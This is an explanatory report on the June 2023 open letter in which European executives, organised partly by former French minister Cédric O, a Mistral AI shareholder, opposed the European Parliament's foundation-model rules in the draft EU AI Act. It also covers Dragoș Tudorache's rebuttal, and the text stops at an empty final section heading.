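# The June 2023 open letter by European executives against the draft EU AI Act

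## Who organised the letter and who signed it

On 30 June 2023, 163 people, most of them heads of European companies, published an open letter against the draft AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union was then negotiating. They wrote that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and its technological sovereignty (its ability to build and control key technology without depending on foreign firms). Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs steering the law through the European Parliament, replied the same day that the signatories had been prompted by a few people with a vested interest.

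### The AI Act up to June 2023

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. Under the draft's risk-based approach, a company's duties depended on how dangerous its use of a system was, regardless of the underlying technology. The draft would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose detailed obligations on uses that the Commission classed as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or rating people's creditworthiness. Chatbots and deepfakes would need a label, and most other software would face no new duties.

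ChatGPT had no obvious place in this scheme. OpenAI launched it in late 2022, when the Commission's draft was more than a year and a half old, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a model has no single use by which a regulator could judge its risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position in December 2022. Parliament took longer, which gave it time to react. MEPs added Article 28b, with duties for every provider of a foundation model (the company or person that develops it and puts it on the market) and further duties for generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Parliament adopted its amended draft on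 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The vote set Parliament's position for the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree a final text. The letter came out sixteen days later, early enough to influence that negotiation. The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), addresses the Commission, Parliament and the "European Council". The European Council is the summit of national leaders, whereas the Council that takes part in a trilogue is the Council of the EU, where ministers sit.

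### The organisers

Three people organised the letter, according to the Reuters report by Mukherjee (2023): Cédric O, a former digital minister of France; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture capital fund La Famiglia; and René Obermann, chairman of the aerospace group Airbus. O seems to have been the driving force, at least in France. *Inetum CEO Jacques Pommeraud signs open letter led by Cédric O* (Pommeraud, 2023), a company statement from the French IT services group, mentions neither of the other two. O also told Reuters that the organisers were aiming mainly at Parliament's version, because Parliament had left the risk-based approach for a technology-based one that was not in the initial text.

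Obermann chaired a manufacturer, and zu Fürstenberg invested in young companies, so she had a general interest in how much European rules would cost them. O had a more specific interest, which drew nearly all of the later criticism.

Cédric O advised the finance minister Pierre Moscovici from 2012 to 2014, then worked for the aerospace supplier Safran, and was a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's political movement, En Marche, according to a biography at the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research. From May 2017 he advised President Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy. He was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post, from March 2019 to May 2022. In July 2022 he founded a consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through that firm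 he became a co-founder and shareholder of the start-up Mistral AI in April 2023, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The dates of his public career and of his work for Mistral come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his hearing before a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. Philippe Latombe, the MP who chaired the hearing, read them out, and O did not dispute them.

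Mistral trains large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had appeared before the same inquiry a day earlier. In the record of that session, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he says the company was founded on 28 April 2023, nine weeks before the letter, and names Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) describes O as an adviser and major shareholder from the launch, while the Prairie Institute calls him a "non-executive co-founder". The sources describe his role differently, but it is fairly clear that he held shares from the start and helped the company in its dealings with governments.

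That work overlapped with the letter. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations. A later Corporate Europe Observatory article on Mistral's lobbying (2024) added that company representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after Mistral was founded. That puts the meeting close to the date of the letter.

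The list of signatories does not show that O, one of the letter's organisers, owned part of Mistral and worked for it. His line has a blank where the others give an institution, and his position reads "Former Secretary of State in charge of digital, France". Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed under Mistral's name, so the company's support for the letter was public.

The size of O's stake is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the shares had "reportedly earned him" €23 million, but did not give a percentage or the price he paid. If he had not sold them, that would be their value on paper. Choiseul France (2024) put the company's value at €2 billion at the end of December 2023. If the €23 million is based on that valuation, O held a little over 1 per cent.

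Both figures are later than the letter. In June 2023 Mistral had only just announced its first funding, a €100 million round that included the French state's investment bank Bpifrance, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. At that point the value of O's shares depended mostly on Mistral's future growth, which the EU's decisions about foundation models could affect. By September 2026 Mistral was worth more than €21 billion, according to Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026), so the old figure does not show what such a holding is worth today.

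### The ethics authority's conditions and O's defence

A French minister who wants to take paid work in a company within three years of leaving office needs an opinion from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), the authority that polices conflicts of interest in public life. O asked for one in the spring of 2022, when he planned his consulting firm. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) the authority approved the plan on conditions:

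- He was not to take a stake in, work for or advise any company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to take decisions about as a minister in the preceding three years. The criminal code punishes this with up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000.
- He was not to work for or lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. For the ministry of public accounts the ban ended on 6 July 2023.
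- He was not to lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, nor former members of his own staff and of certain other ministers' staffs who still held public posts, for three years after their working relationship ended.

For other digital companies, HATVP only suggested that O consult it before taking one as a client or buying a stake. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstates the restriction when it says HATVP forbade him to own shares in tech companies. O cannot have supervised Mistral as a minister, because it did not exist then. HATVP had reasoned the same way about the consulting firm, which did not exist yet either. The conditions do not mention the EU institutions. As worded, they allowed O to hold Mistral shares and organise a letter to Brussels, but not to lobby his old ministries, or ministers from his own time in government, on Mistral's behalf.

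In December 2023 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had shaped France's position on the AI Act in order to weaken it, and referred to O's "spectacular enrichment". The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, answered that it was HATVP's job to ensure that former ministers had no conflicts of interest, and that the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest. Both statements appear in PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), which summarises reporting by the news site Euractiv.

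Barrot's answer relied heavily on HATVP, whose later record only partly supports him. In June 2024 the authority confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O. That September, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his next venture, an education company, on similar terms, without mentioning Mistral. In February 2026, Latombe questioned HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about rulings that had looked too lenient. He gave the example of an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. The description fits O. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could make people respect its conditions, and that it had recently adopted a plan of checks to improve this.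 He added that the authority forbids fewer than one move in ten and attaches conditions to three in four. O's treatment in 2022 was therefore the usual one. Maïa did not say that O had broken any condition, but he conceded that the safeguard Barrot had relied on might be weak.

At the hearing of May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the MP who led the questioning, put it to O that his position on the AI Act had shifted when he moved from the government to Mistral, and that people speak differently for a state and for a company. O replied under oath that his positions had "not changed one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He said the negotiation had begun while he was a minister, but the provisions he objected to entered the text only in September 2023. That date cannot be right for the rules he attacked in June 2023. He may have had in mind the later idea of grading models by the computing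 power used to train them, which he also criticised at the hearing. The error does little to weaken his argument, because Parliament's rules for foundation models also came a year after he left office.

It is less certain that O's views stayed the same. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him at a New York technology conference in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He added that he would accept different frameworks in Europe and the United States to get it. The group overstates the change when it calls this the opposite of his later stance, because a person can want strict rules for dangerous uses of AI and still object to rules for the models themselves. In 2026 O was still asking for tougher rules on AI products for children, the field of his new company. His position on a common transatlantic framework did change, though. He was ready to do without one in 2022, but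 the letter of June 2023 made it a priority.

Consistency answers only half of the charge, since a person can hold the same opinion for years and then acquire a financial interest in it. French law defines a conflict of interest as an interference between a public interest and other interests that could influence, or appear to influence, how someone exercises a function. O was no longer a minister in June 2023, so the letter itself is hard to fit under that definition. His seat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI fits it better. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mensch also sat on the committee, as did members from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. At the hearing, nobody asked O how large his stake was or whether he had kept to HATVP's conditions.

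### The signatories

Two more signatories had stakes in Mistral that did not appear on the list. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin signed as co-founders of Alan, a French health insurer. According to Fortune, both were also advisers to Mistral and major shareholders from its launch, and Alan became a shareholder and rented office space to the start-up. Samuelian-Werve says he brought in a "large majority" of Mistral's backers. Counting O and the three founders who run the company, at least six signatories had a direct interest in Mistral, and three of them disclosed it.

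The other 157 of the 163 signatories came mostly from businesses that were more likely to buy AI than to build it. Many were from large groups such as Siemens, Renault, Schneider Electric, Continental, E.ON, Engie, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, as well as Danone, Carrefour, Accor and the toy and puzzle maker Ravensburger. Many of the German signatories came from family firms, and seven people across the whole list, including a member of the Peugeot family, gave "Owner Family" as all or part of their position. About fifty signed as founders or co-founders. A few of these had built big companies long before, like Yves Guillemot of the games publisher Ubisoft, but most ran start-ups such as BlaBlaCar, Celonis and Personio.

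A smaller group of signatories are investors and bankers, including zu Fürstenberg, Niklas Zennström of the venture firm Atomico and the heads of Berenberg and Oddo BHF. The trade associations MEDEF (the French employers' federation), France Digitale, the German AI Association and the German Startups Association also signed. A few academics did too, among them Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of the Sorbonne.

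The signatories are overwhelmingly from French and German companies. A few companies from other countries are also represented, including the brewer Heineken and the navigation firm TomTom from the Netherlands, Cellnex from Spain and the media group Schibsted from Norway. Surprisingly, the list includes nobody from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, or from Aleph Alpha, the German start-up that Corporate Europe Observatory names alongside Mistral as a lobbyist against rules for foundation models.

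The American giant on the list is Meta, through Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist and also a professor at New York University. His signature also carried weight because, as Mukherjee pointed out, he is one of three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, and the other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed earlier open letters that called for regulation or warned of extinction. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and LeCun's signature does not prove that the company supported the letter.

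The same care applies to other well-known companies, because the list consists of individuals and their posts. The chief executives of Siemens and Renault, Roland Busch and Luca de Meo, both signed, as did Siemens's chairman and Renault's chief scientific officer. At Airbus, Obermann signed as chairman, along with two board members, Catherine Guillouard and Amparo Moraleda, but the chief executive did not. Heineken's only signatory was Michel de Carvalho, listed as executive director. "Heineken Holding N.V." also appears in the entry for Hermann Hauser of the chip designer ARM, probably because of an error in the table.

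Published counts of the signatories differ, partly because some signatories share an institution. Reports of "more than 160 executives" count people, although some of the 163 are professors or officials of associations. Corporate Europe Observatory's "150 European companies" is close to the number of organisations. Airbus and Mistral each have three signatories, ten other organisations have two, and Cédric O is listed without an institution. Counting only the first institution beside each name gives 148 organisations, of which about 135 are companies and the rest are universities, associations, research centres and public bodies. Pommeraud's statement of July 2023 gives "more than 120" French and European signatories, which may come from an earlier version of the list.

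## The executives' case against Parliament's draft

The executives criticised the AI Act as a whole, but they discussed only Parliament's rules for foundation models in any detail. Most of those rules are in Article 28b, one of Parliament's several hundred amendments to the Commission's text.

### The duties in Article 28b

Parliament's definition of a foundation model required training "at scale" and a design for general output, but it set no minimum size. Parliament defined "large training runs" elsewhere in the draft by the computing power they need, but did not use the term in Article 28b. A start-up's model therefore came under the same duties as OpenAI's if it was general enough. The duties applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

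Before releasing a foundation model in the EU, a provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce the harm that it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- train only on datasets whose sources it had examined for suitability and bias, and correct for the bias it found;
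- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand the model's outputs), corrigibility (how well they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and test for all of these during design and development;
- follow standards for saving energy and resources, once the EU had published them, and build in a way to measure consumption;
- write technical documentation and instructions that would let other companies build lawful products on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after release;
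- set up a quality management system, meaning internal procedures to ensure and document that it complied with the article;
- register the model in a public EU database.

The database entry alone, which competitors could have read in full, had to describe the data sources, the computing power and training time, the benchmark and test results, and every risk the provider had left in place and why.

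Article 28b mentioned independent experts twice, both times after the words "such as", so a provider could have chosen a method other than outside review. The article also did not require providers to wait for an authority's approval. Parliament noted in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, that methods for outside audits of foundation models were still under development.

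Makers of generative AI had three further duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. They had to train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. And they had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Companies that turned someone else's foundation model into a generative system also had these duties.

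### The fines, and an illustration

Article 71 of the same draft set the penalties. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 28b was €10 million or 2 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives the potential fine for non-compliance as €40 million or 7 per cent, but Parliament reserved that level for the practices it banned. A company that gave false or incomplete information in response to a request from the authorities could be fined separately, up to €5 million or 1 per cent.

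Suppose a start-up with ten employees and no revenue wanted to release a text-generating model under an open-source licence. Parliament's draft of the AI Act would mostly not have applied during development, because it exempted research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. That exemption would have ended with the release. The draft also exempted open-source components, but not foundation models.

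The start-up would in practice have had to start this work before release, because at release it had to show that it had dealt with risks throughout development. It would have had to check its data before training, test the model for foreseeable harms, add safeguards against illegal output, write the documentation and the copyright summary, set up a quality system and register the model in the database. It would also have had to keep the documentation for ten years, even if it abandoned the model sooner.

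A start-up with no turnover that breached Article 28b could be fined up to €10 million, because the maximum fine was €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher. The fixed sum is the higher of the two for every company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €2 billion, but it could pay that, whereas a €10 million fine might bankrupt the start-up. Even Mistral, which was not a typical start-up, had just announced a first funding round only ten times that size.

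The authorities would probably have set fines well below the maximum. Parliament told them to consider a company's size and turnover, told member states to consider the economic viability of start-ups when setting penalties, and allowed orders or warnings instead of fines. But it did not set a lower maximum for small companies.

### Rules for the model or rules for its use

The English version of the letter, *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, starts by objecting that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". The same model can write birthday invitations or sort job applications. Under the Commission's original scheme, only sorting applications would bring heavy duties, and these would fall on the company that offers the sorting tool. Under Article 28b, the maker of the model would have duties whether or not anyone used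 it to sort applications.

This is the "technology-based approach" that Cédric O complained about to Mukherjee. His complaint accurately describes whom Article 28b covered. It is less clear whether Parliament had abandoned the risk-based approach. Parliament wrote in a recital that the new duties "do not amount to" treating foundation models as high-risk systems, and Sidley read the text the same way. The German AI Association, whose chief executive and chairman both signed the letter, disagreed. Krempl and Hahn report in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* that it had complained that Parliament was putting these models "under general suspicion".

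Philipp Hacker, who signed the letter, had already made a legal version of the objection in *Stellungnahme* (Hacker, 2023), a written statement for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023. He assessed the version of Article 28b that Parliament's committees had approved earlier that month. He thought the draft was moving in the right direction and approved of the term "foundation model". His main objection was to the duty to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. He wrote that imposing this duty on every foundation model in effect classified them all as high-risk. He argued that developers would spend money on dangers that might never arise, whereas a company that puts a model to a particular use can see which dangers are real. He compared models to screws and bolts, whose manufacturer has to meet strict aerospace standards for those that go into a spacecraft but not for those sold in a hardware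 shop.

The comparison works well for dangers that depend on context, but less well for a defect inside the model. An engineer can test a bolt before using it, but a company that rents access to a language model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. One of Parliament's reasons for Article 28b was that companies further down the chain lack control over how the model is made, and so have little power against its maker.

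Hacker accepted part of that reasoning. He thought the risk of discrimination was too great to leave to the companies that use a model, so he wanted developers to check their training data for it. He also wanted all developers to meet rules on transparency, cybersecurity, sustainability and harmful content, with stricter rules on harmful content than Parliament proposed. He therefore agreed with Parliament that developers should have binding duties, but disagreed about which risks they should deal with at the source.

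His phrase about high-risk classification is also too strong for the text that Parliament adopted. Providers of high-risk systems had to put them through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, and give them the CE mark that the EU uses for regulated products. Article 28b required neither. The maximum fine for breaching the data rules for high-risk systems was €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, twice the maximum for breaching Article 28b.

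A harsher passage in Hacker's statement concerns the Council's text, which required a provider to analyse every possible high-risk use of its model. Hacker wrote that a full system of risk management for such versatile models borders on the impossible, and that the cost would probably be prohibitive for open-source developers and many smaller companies. Parliament's draft covered only "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Hacker shared the executives' concern about competition, which he wrote applied to Parliament's version too, but he did not call compliance with Article 28b nearly impossible.

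O's other point was that the rules for models were "not in the initial text". He was right, but others criticized the omission. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the Commission's proposal "a poor fit for foundation models". Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* says that a system designed without a specific use would automatically escape the proposal's high-risk category, which in effect exempted its developer from several requirements. The statement, which had 57 individual and institutional supporters, called for the law to cover such systems throughout their life cycle. The Council had also added rules for general-purpose systems before Parliament did, so by June 2023 a return to the Commission's text would have left a gap that both legislators had tried to fill.

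### From compliance costs to lost influence

The executives next claimed that companies "developing and implementing" foundation models would face disproportionate costs and liability risks. The best argument for this is that much of the compliance work costs about the same whatever the company's size. A start-up needs a quality system, a testing programme and documentation however few customers it has, while Google can spread the expense over enormous sales. Rules meant to restrain powerful companies may therefore protect them from competition.

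The executives did not make this argument in the letter, however, and gave little else to support the claim. They cited no article of the draft and named no company that intended to leave. Whether a cost is disproportionate depends on its size and on what the public gets in return, and they estimated neither.

Hacker made a more specific argument about the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. He supported disclosure because it would help authors enforce their rights, but even experts often disagree about whether copyright protects a particular work. If a developer had to settle that question for each of 20 million images, he wrote, the cost would be practically prohibitive. He proposed letting developers disclose everything that copyright might cover and leaving authors to assert their claims. Parliament could have addressed his concern by drafting the duty more clearly, without giving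 it up.

The letter is vague about liability. Article 28b did not itself entitle anyone to damages. In discussing the Council's text, Hacker pointed to a separate EU proposal on AI liability, which would have made it easier to claim damages from a company that had broken the AI Act. That proposal would have applied to breaches of Parliament's rules as well. The executives' worry about liability was therefore reasonable, although it depended largely on a second law that the EU had not yet adopted.

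The claim about companies "implementing" the models needs more qualification, and it matters because most of the signatories were more likely to buy AI than to build it. Sidley points out that Article 28b did not cover a company that merely used a foundation model. However, a company that built its own applications on a rented model might well count as a provider. Buyers could expect to pay some of the developers' costs through higher prices, but they also stood to gain from the documentation duty. A manufacturer that puts a language model into a high-risk product has to show that the product is lawful, which requires information that only the model's maker has.

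The executives predicted high costs, and said that innovative companies would then move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital. This is doubtful for existing companies, because the AI Act was to apply to anyone who put a model on the EU market, wherever they were based. A French start-up that moved to California would still have had to comply with Article 28b to serve French customers. The argument is stronger for investors. An American start-up can grow in its home market before it has to deal with European rules, while a European one would normally face them from its first release. Investors who could choose between the two therefore had some reason to prefer the American company.

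The executives expected the result to be "a critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. For that to happen, European businesses would have to go without good models, including American ones. This was conceivable, because in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the new laws proved too hard to comply with, though he then reversed his position, as Mukherjee reported. If American companies complied and stayed, Europeans would have the same tools as everyone else but would depend on foreign suppliers. The executives also feared this loss of technological sovereignty, but it would not necessarily make anyone less productive.

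In their last and most ambitious argument, the executives compared generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip, and wrote that states with the most powerful language models would have "a decisive competitive advantage". They expected such models to replace search engines and become people's everyday assistants, and so to influence culture as well as the economy. Developments in AI since then make this look much less exaggerated than it may have in 2023. The argument is a good reason for wanting strong European models, but it does not show that Article 28b was holding them back. The Bundestag committee noted, in a question that Hacker answered, that nearly three quarters of large foundation models already came from the United States and another 15 per cent from China. The AI Act was not yet in force, so it could not have caused that gap directly. Hacker's own remedy was public money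 for computing infrastructure, and he thought the €300 million under discussion in Germany would most likely be too little.

### What the executives accepted and what they wanted

The executives wrote that there was an "undeniable need" for regulation, and they accepted a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety tests before a new model comes out. But they objected to anchoring the regulation of generative AI in law with "a rigid compliance logic".

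The executives instead wanted the AI Act to state only broad principles, under a risk-based approach. A dedicated EU body of experts would apply these principles and keep adapting them to new technology and risks, through a procedure developed "in dialogue with the economy". They also wanted a transatlantic framework, with a legally binding level playing field. Tudorache replied that the draft already contained their suggestions.

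The executives proposed an expert body because people knew very little about the real risks and uses of generative AI, so detailed rules fixed in law might soon be wrong. Parliament was similarly uncertain, but concluded that it had to clarify what model providers owed to everyone else. The executives have a point about speed, since amending an EU law takes years. But Article 28b was not especially rigid. It used words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", referred to the state of the art, and let providers experiment with their quality systems. A company might more reasonably have complained that it could not tell in advance what would be enough to comply. Handing the details to an expert body would not have removed that uncertainty, because companies would have had to wait for the body's decisions.

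Two press reports made the proposal look more self-serving than it was. The Decoder's *More than 150 European companies say EU AI Act is a bad idea* (2023) described a "regulatory body of industry experts". The executives had asked for experts "at EU level" without saying they should come from industry, although the promised dialogue would have given companies some influence. Krempl and Hahn reported that the executives considered self-regulation sufficient for the three requirements. Neither language version of the letter contains that claim, and a public regulator with a binding framework would be quite different from self-regulation.

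The two versions do differ on how much the executives conceded. The German one, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*, has the same structure and the same list of signatories, but departs from the English at three important points:

| Subject | English version | German version (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers owe | Duty of care in model development | Transparency in the process of model development |
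| Status of the three requirements | They "must be enforced" | They must of course be examined |
| Departure of companies and capital | Regulation "could" lead to it | Regulation will very probably lead to it |

The German verb in the second row, *prüfen*, is ambiguous. It can mean considering whether to have a requirement or checking that a company meets it. Even in the second sense, it is weaker than "enforced" because it implies no penalty. All three differences make the German version more hostile to Parliament's draft, with a firmer warning and smaller concessions. Loose translation may explain them, and the shared list of signatories does not show which wording each one approved.

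The change from duty of care to transparency is the most significant of the three. A developer can meet a transparency rule by disclosing that its model is dangerous, but a duty of care would require it to take reasonable steps to make the model safer. In the English wording, the executives accepted the principle behind much of Article 28b and disputed how to put it into law, but they conceded much less in the German wording.

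## The rebuttal by Dragoș Tudorache and other MEPs

Tudorache replied through the press on the day the letter appeared. Mukherjee reported that he told Reuters the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and had reacted to "the stimulus of a few who have a vested interest". AP quoted almost the same sentence, but without the word "carefully" or the mention of a vested interest. In the version Krempl and Hahn published, he regretted that "the aggressive lobby of a few is hijacking other serious companies".

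He also denied that the executives had proposed anything new, telling AP that the legislation already included their "only concrete suggestions". These were an "industry-led process" for setting standards, a seat at the table for industry in governance, and a "light regulatory regime" based on transparency. Krempl and Hahn quote him as adding "Nothing else" after this list.

Tudorache made three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the signatories had not read the draft properly, that it already contained what they wanted, and that a few people with a vested interest had persuaded the rest to sign.

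### Other MEPs and the Commission

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published three days after the letter, says that MEPs and the Commission "reacted angrily" and quotes Tudorache. The anger is harder to connect with anyone else, because Mukherjee, AP, and Krempl and Hahn quote no commissioner or other lawmaker on the letter, including the shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a law for the other political groups.

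Tudorache's co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, gave an interview that appeared on 5 July. *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) quotes him as saying that lawmakers wanted AI "to thrive and grow", with as much legal certainty as possible and support for developers and users. He was answering a question about whether AI might wipe out humanity, and he did not mention the executives.

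Commissioner Thierry Breton had made a similar case twelve days before the letter, arguing in *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate. The executives, by contrast, expected regulation to drive innovative companies away. Breton's argument is a weak defence of Article 28b, given how vague the article's wording was.

### Whether the signatories had read the draft

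The executives gave Tudorache some grounds for suspicion. They called for a dedicated EU body of experts without mentioning that Parliament had just proposed an AI Office, and they called for safety tests without mentioning that Article 28b required them. Anyone who knew the draft well would probably have explained why these provisions fell short.

Some signatories clearly knew the draft, though. Hacker had analysed an earlier version for the Bundestag. The German AI Association, whose two leaders signed the letter, published a press release on the day of Parliament's vote that criticised the text for an "unfounded and disproportionate" fear of a new technology (in translation) and listed the areas it wanted Parliament to rework (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Nobody can say how many of the other signatories had read the draft, and the heads of large companies usually leave such reading to their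 staff. In any case, the executives were correct in their central claim that the draft regulated foundation models regardless of their use.

### Whether their suggestions were already in the draft

Tudorache's list of suggestions includes industry-led standards, which the executives did not ask for, and omits the transatlantic framework they wanted. The table compares the requests in the English version of the letter, headed *Artificial Intelligence*, with the closest provisions the European Parliament had adopted.

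| The executives' request | Closest provision in Parliament's draft | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Tests during design and development (Article 28b) | Little |
| Standard labels for AI-generated content | Labels for deepfakes, and notice to people dealing with an AI system (Article 52) | A label for all generated content |
| Dialogue with business | An advisory forum and regular talks with model developers (Articles 56b and 58) | Little |
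| Broad principles instead of detailed law | Technical standards to fill in general wording (Article 40) | The duties themselves stayed in the law |
| An expert EU body to apply and adapt the rules | The AI Office (Articles 56 to 58) | Power to make binding decisions |
| A binding transatlantic framework | Cooperation with foreign authorities and international partners (Articles 56b and 58a) | Any binding agreement |

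Article 40 comes closest to the "industry-led process" that Tudorache described. Within two months of the law's entry into force, the Commission would have had to ask Europe's standards organisations to write technical standards for all the law's requirements. If a model met a published standard, its developer could presume that the model complied with the parts of Article 28b that the standard covered. The organisations could also revise a standard without a new law, so the details could change with the technology.

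"Industry-led" is still a little too strong. Parliament wanted the standards bodies to promote innovation and competitiveness, but also wanted them to represent a balance of interests, including those of civil society and researchers. If the standards bodies refused a request, took too long or produced an inadequate standard, the Commission could write its own specifications under Article 41, after consulting the AI Office and its advisory forum. In June 2023 the executives were judging a law whose practical demands depended largely on standards that did not yet exist.

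The draft did give industry a role in governance. The advisory forum was to meet at least four times a year, and its members would include large companies, start-ups and smaller firms alongside civil society, academics, employers and trade unions. The AI Office also had to hold regular talks with developers about how their foundation models complied with Article 28b. The forum could write opinions and recommendations, but only representatives of the national supervisory authorities could vote on the management board, and no board member could have a commercial interest in the law's application. Tudorache was still right on this point, because the executives had asked only for dialogue.

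Tudorache's rebuttal was weaker on the expert body. The executives wanted it to put the law's principles into practice and adapt them continuously. The Commission had proposed a board to advise it, which Parliament replaced with an independent AI Office with its own staff. Besides coordinating national regulators, the Office would monitor foundation models, explain how the law applied to them, publish guidelines on what counts as a large training run, and recommend changes to the lists of banned and high-risk uses. But national authorities would still enforce the law under Articles 59 and 63, and only the Commission and the legislators could change the rules.

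Suppose the French authority considered a Paris start-up's safety tests sufficient and the German authority did not. The authority of the country where the alleged breach took place would lead the case, and the two would have to look for a consensus. The AI Office could mediate, coordinate a joint investigation and give an opinion, but its tasks did not include deciding the case or imposing a fine. The final law gave the Commission and its AI Office powers closer to these over general-purpose AI models. Under Parliament's version, a company that wanted one expert regulator for all of Europe could still have to deal with up to 27 national ones.

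Article 58a offered another way to keep the rules up to date, by having the AI Office and Europe's benchmarking authorities develop ways of measuring AI systems, particularly foundation models. Parliament described such guidance as "non-binding" in a recital about high-risk systems. But Article 28b required developers to take it into account when fulfilling their duties, so a company that ignored it would have had trouble showing that its tests were good enough. The AI Office could therefore have influenced what the law required in practice, although it could not change the law.

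How well this would have worked depended on the benchmarks. Maximilian Gahntz supported Parliament's rules, but in Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, he wrote that benchmarks go out of date quickly, cover only some of the risks, and often come from the developers whose models they measure. He wanted the AI Office to consult experts with no current ties to industry. That would have made the guidance more credible but limited the influence that Tudorache was promoting to the executives.

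The transatlantic framework was the request furthest from the draft. Parliament wanted the Commission to seek "regulatory alignment" with like-minded countries when it wrote technical specifications, and to explore agreements on recognising each other's test results. None of this would have bound American companies in their home market. The AI Act alone could not have created common binding rules, because the United States would have had to agree to them. Tudorache could fairly have told the executives that Parliament could not supply such a framework, but he could not say that the draft already contained it.

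### How light the regime was

Tudorache's description of the regime as "light" is defensible when compared with the rules for high-risk systems, which required a conformity assessment. Parliament also accepted that the industry's own methods of testing models could partly replace an outside audit. But this comparison with high-risk systems would have done little to reassure a small developer that had to do all the work in Article 28b before its first release.

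The statement that the draft required transparency and "nothing else" is wrong. The technical documentation, the database entry, the copyright summary and the notice that people are dealing with AI fit that description fairly well. But a developer that disclosed everything would still have broken the law if it had done nothing to reduce foreseeable harm, check its data for bias or prevent illegal output. Parliament wrote that the duties should guarantee "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which disclosure alone could not do.

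Other supporters of the rules described them more accurately in this respect. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), a Le Monde article by fourteen AI specialists, described them as a common-sense minimum that included preventing and reducing risks as well as transparency. But it overstated the rules on outside testing by claiming that independent experts would have to test every model before its release and regularly afterwards. Gahntz likewise thought that Parliament had required the involvement of such experts, but Article 28b mentioned them only as one possible method.

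### The vested interest

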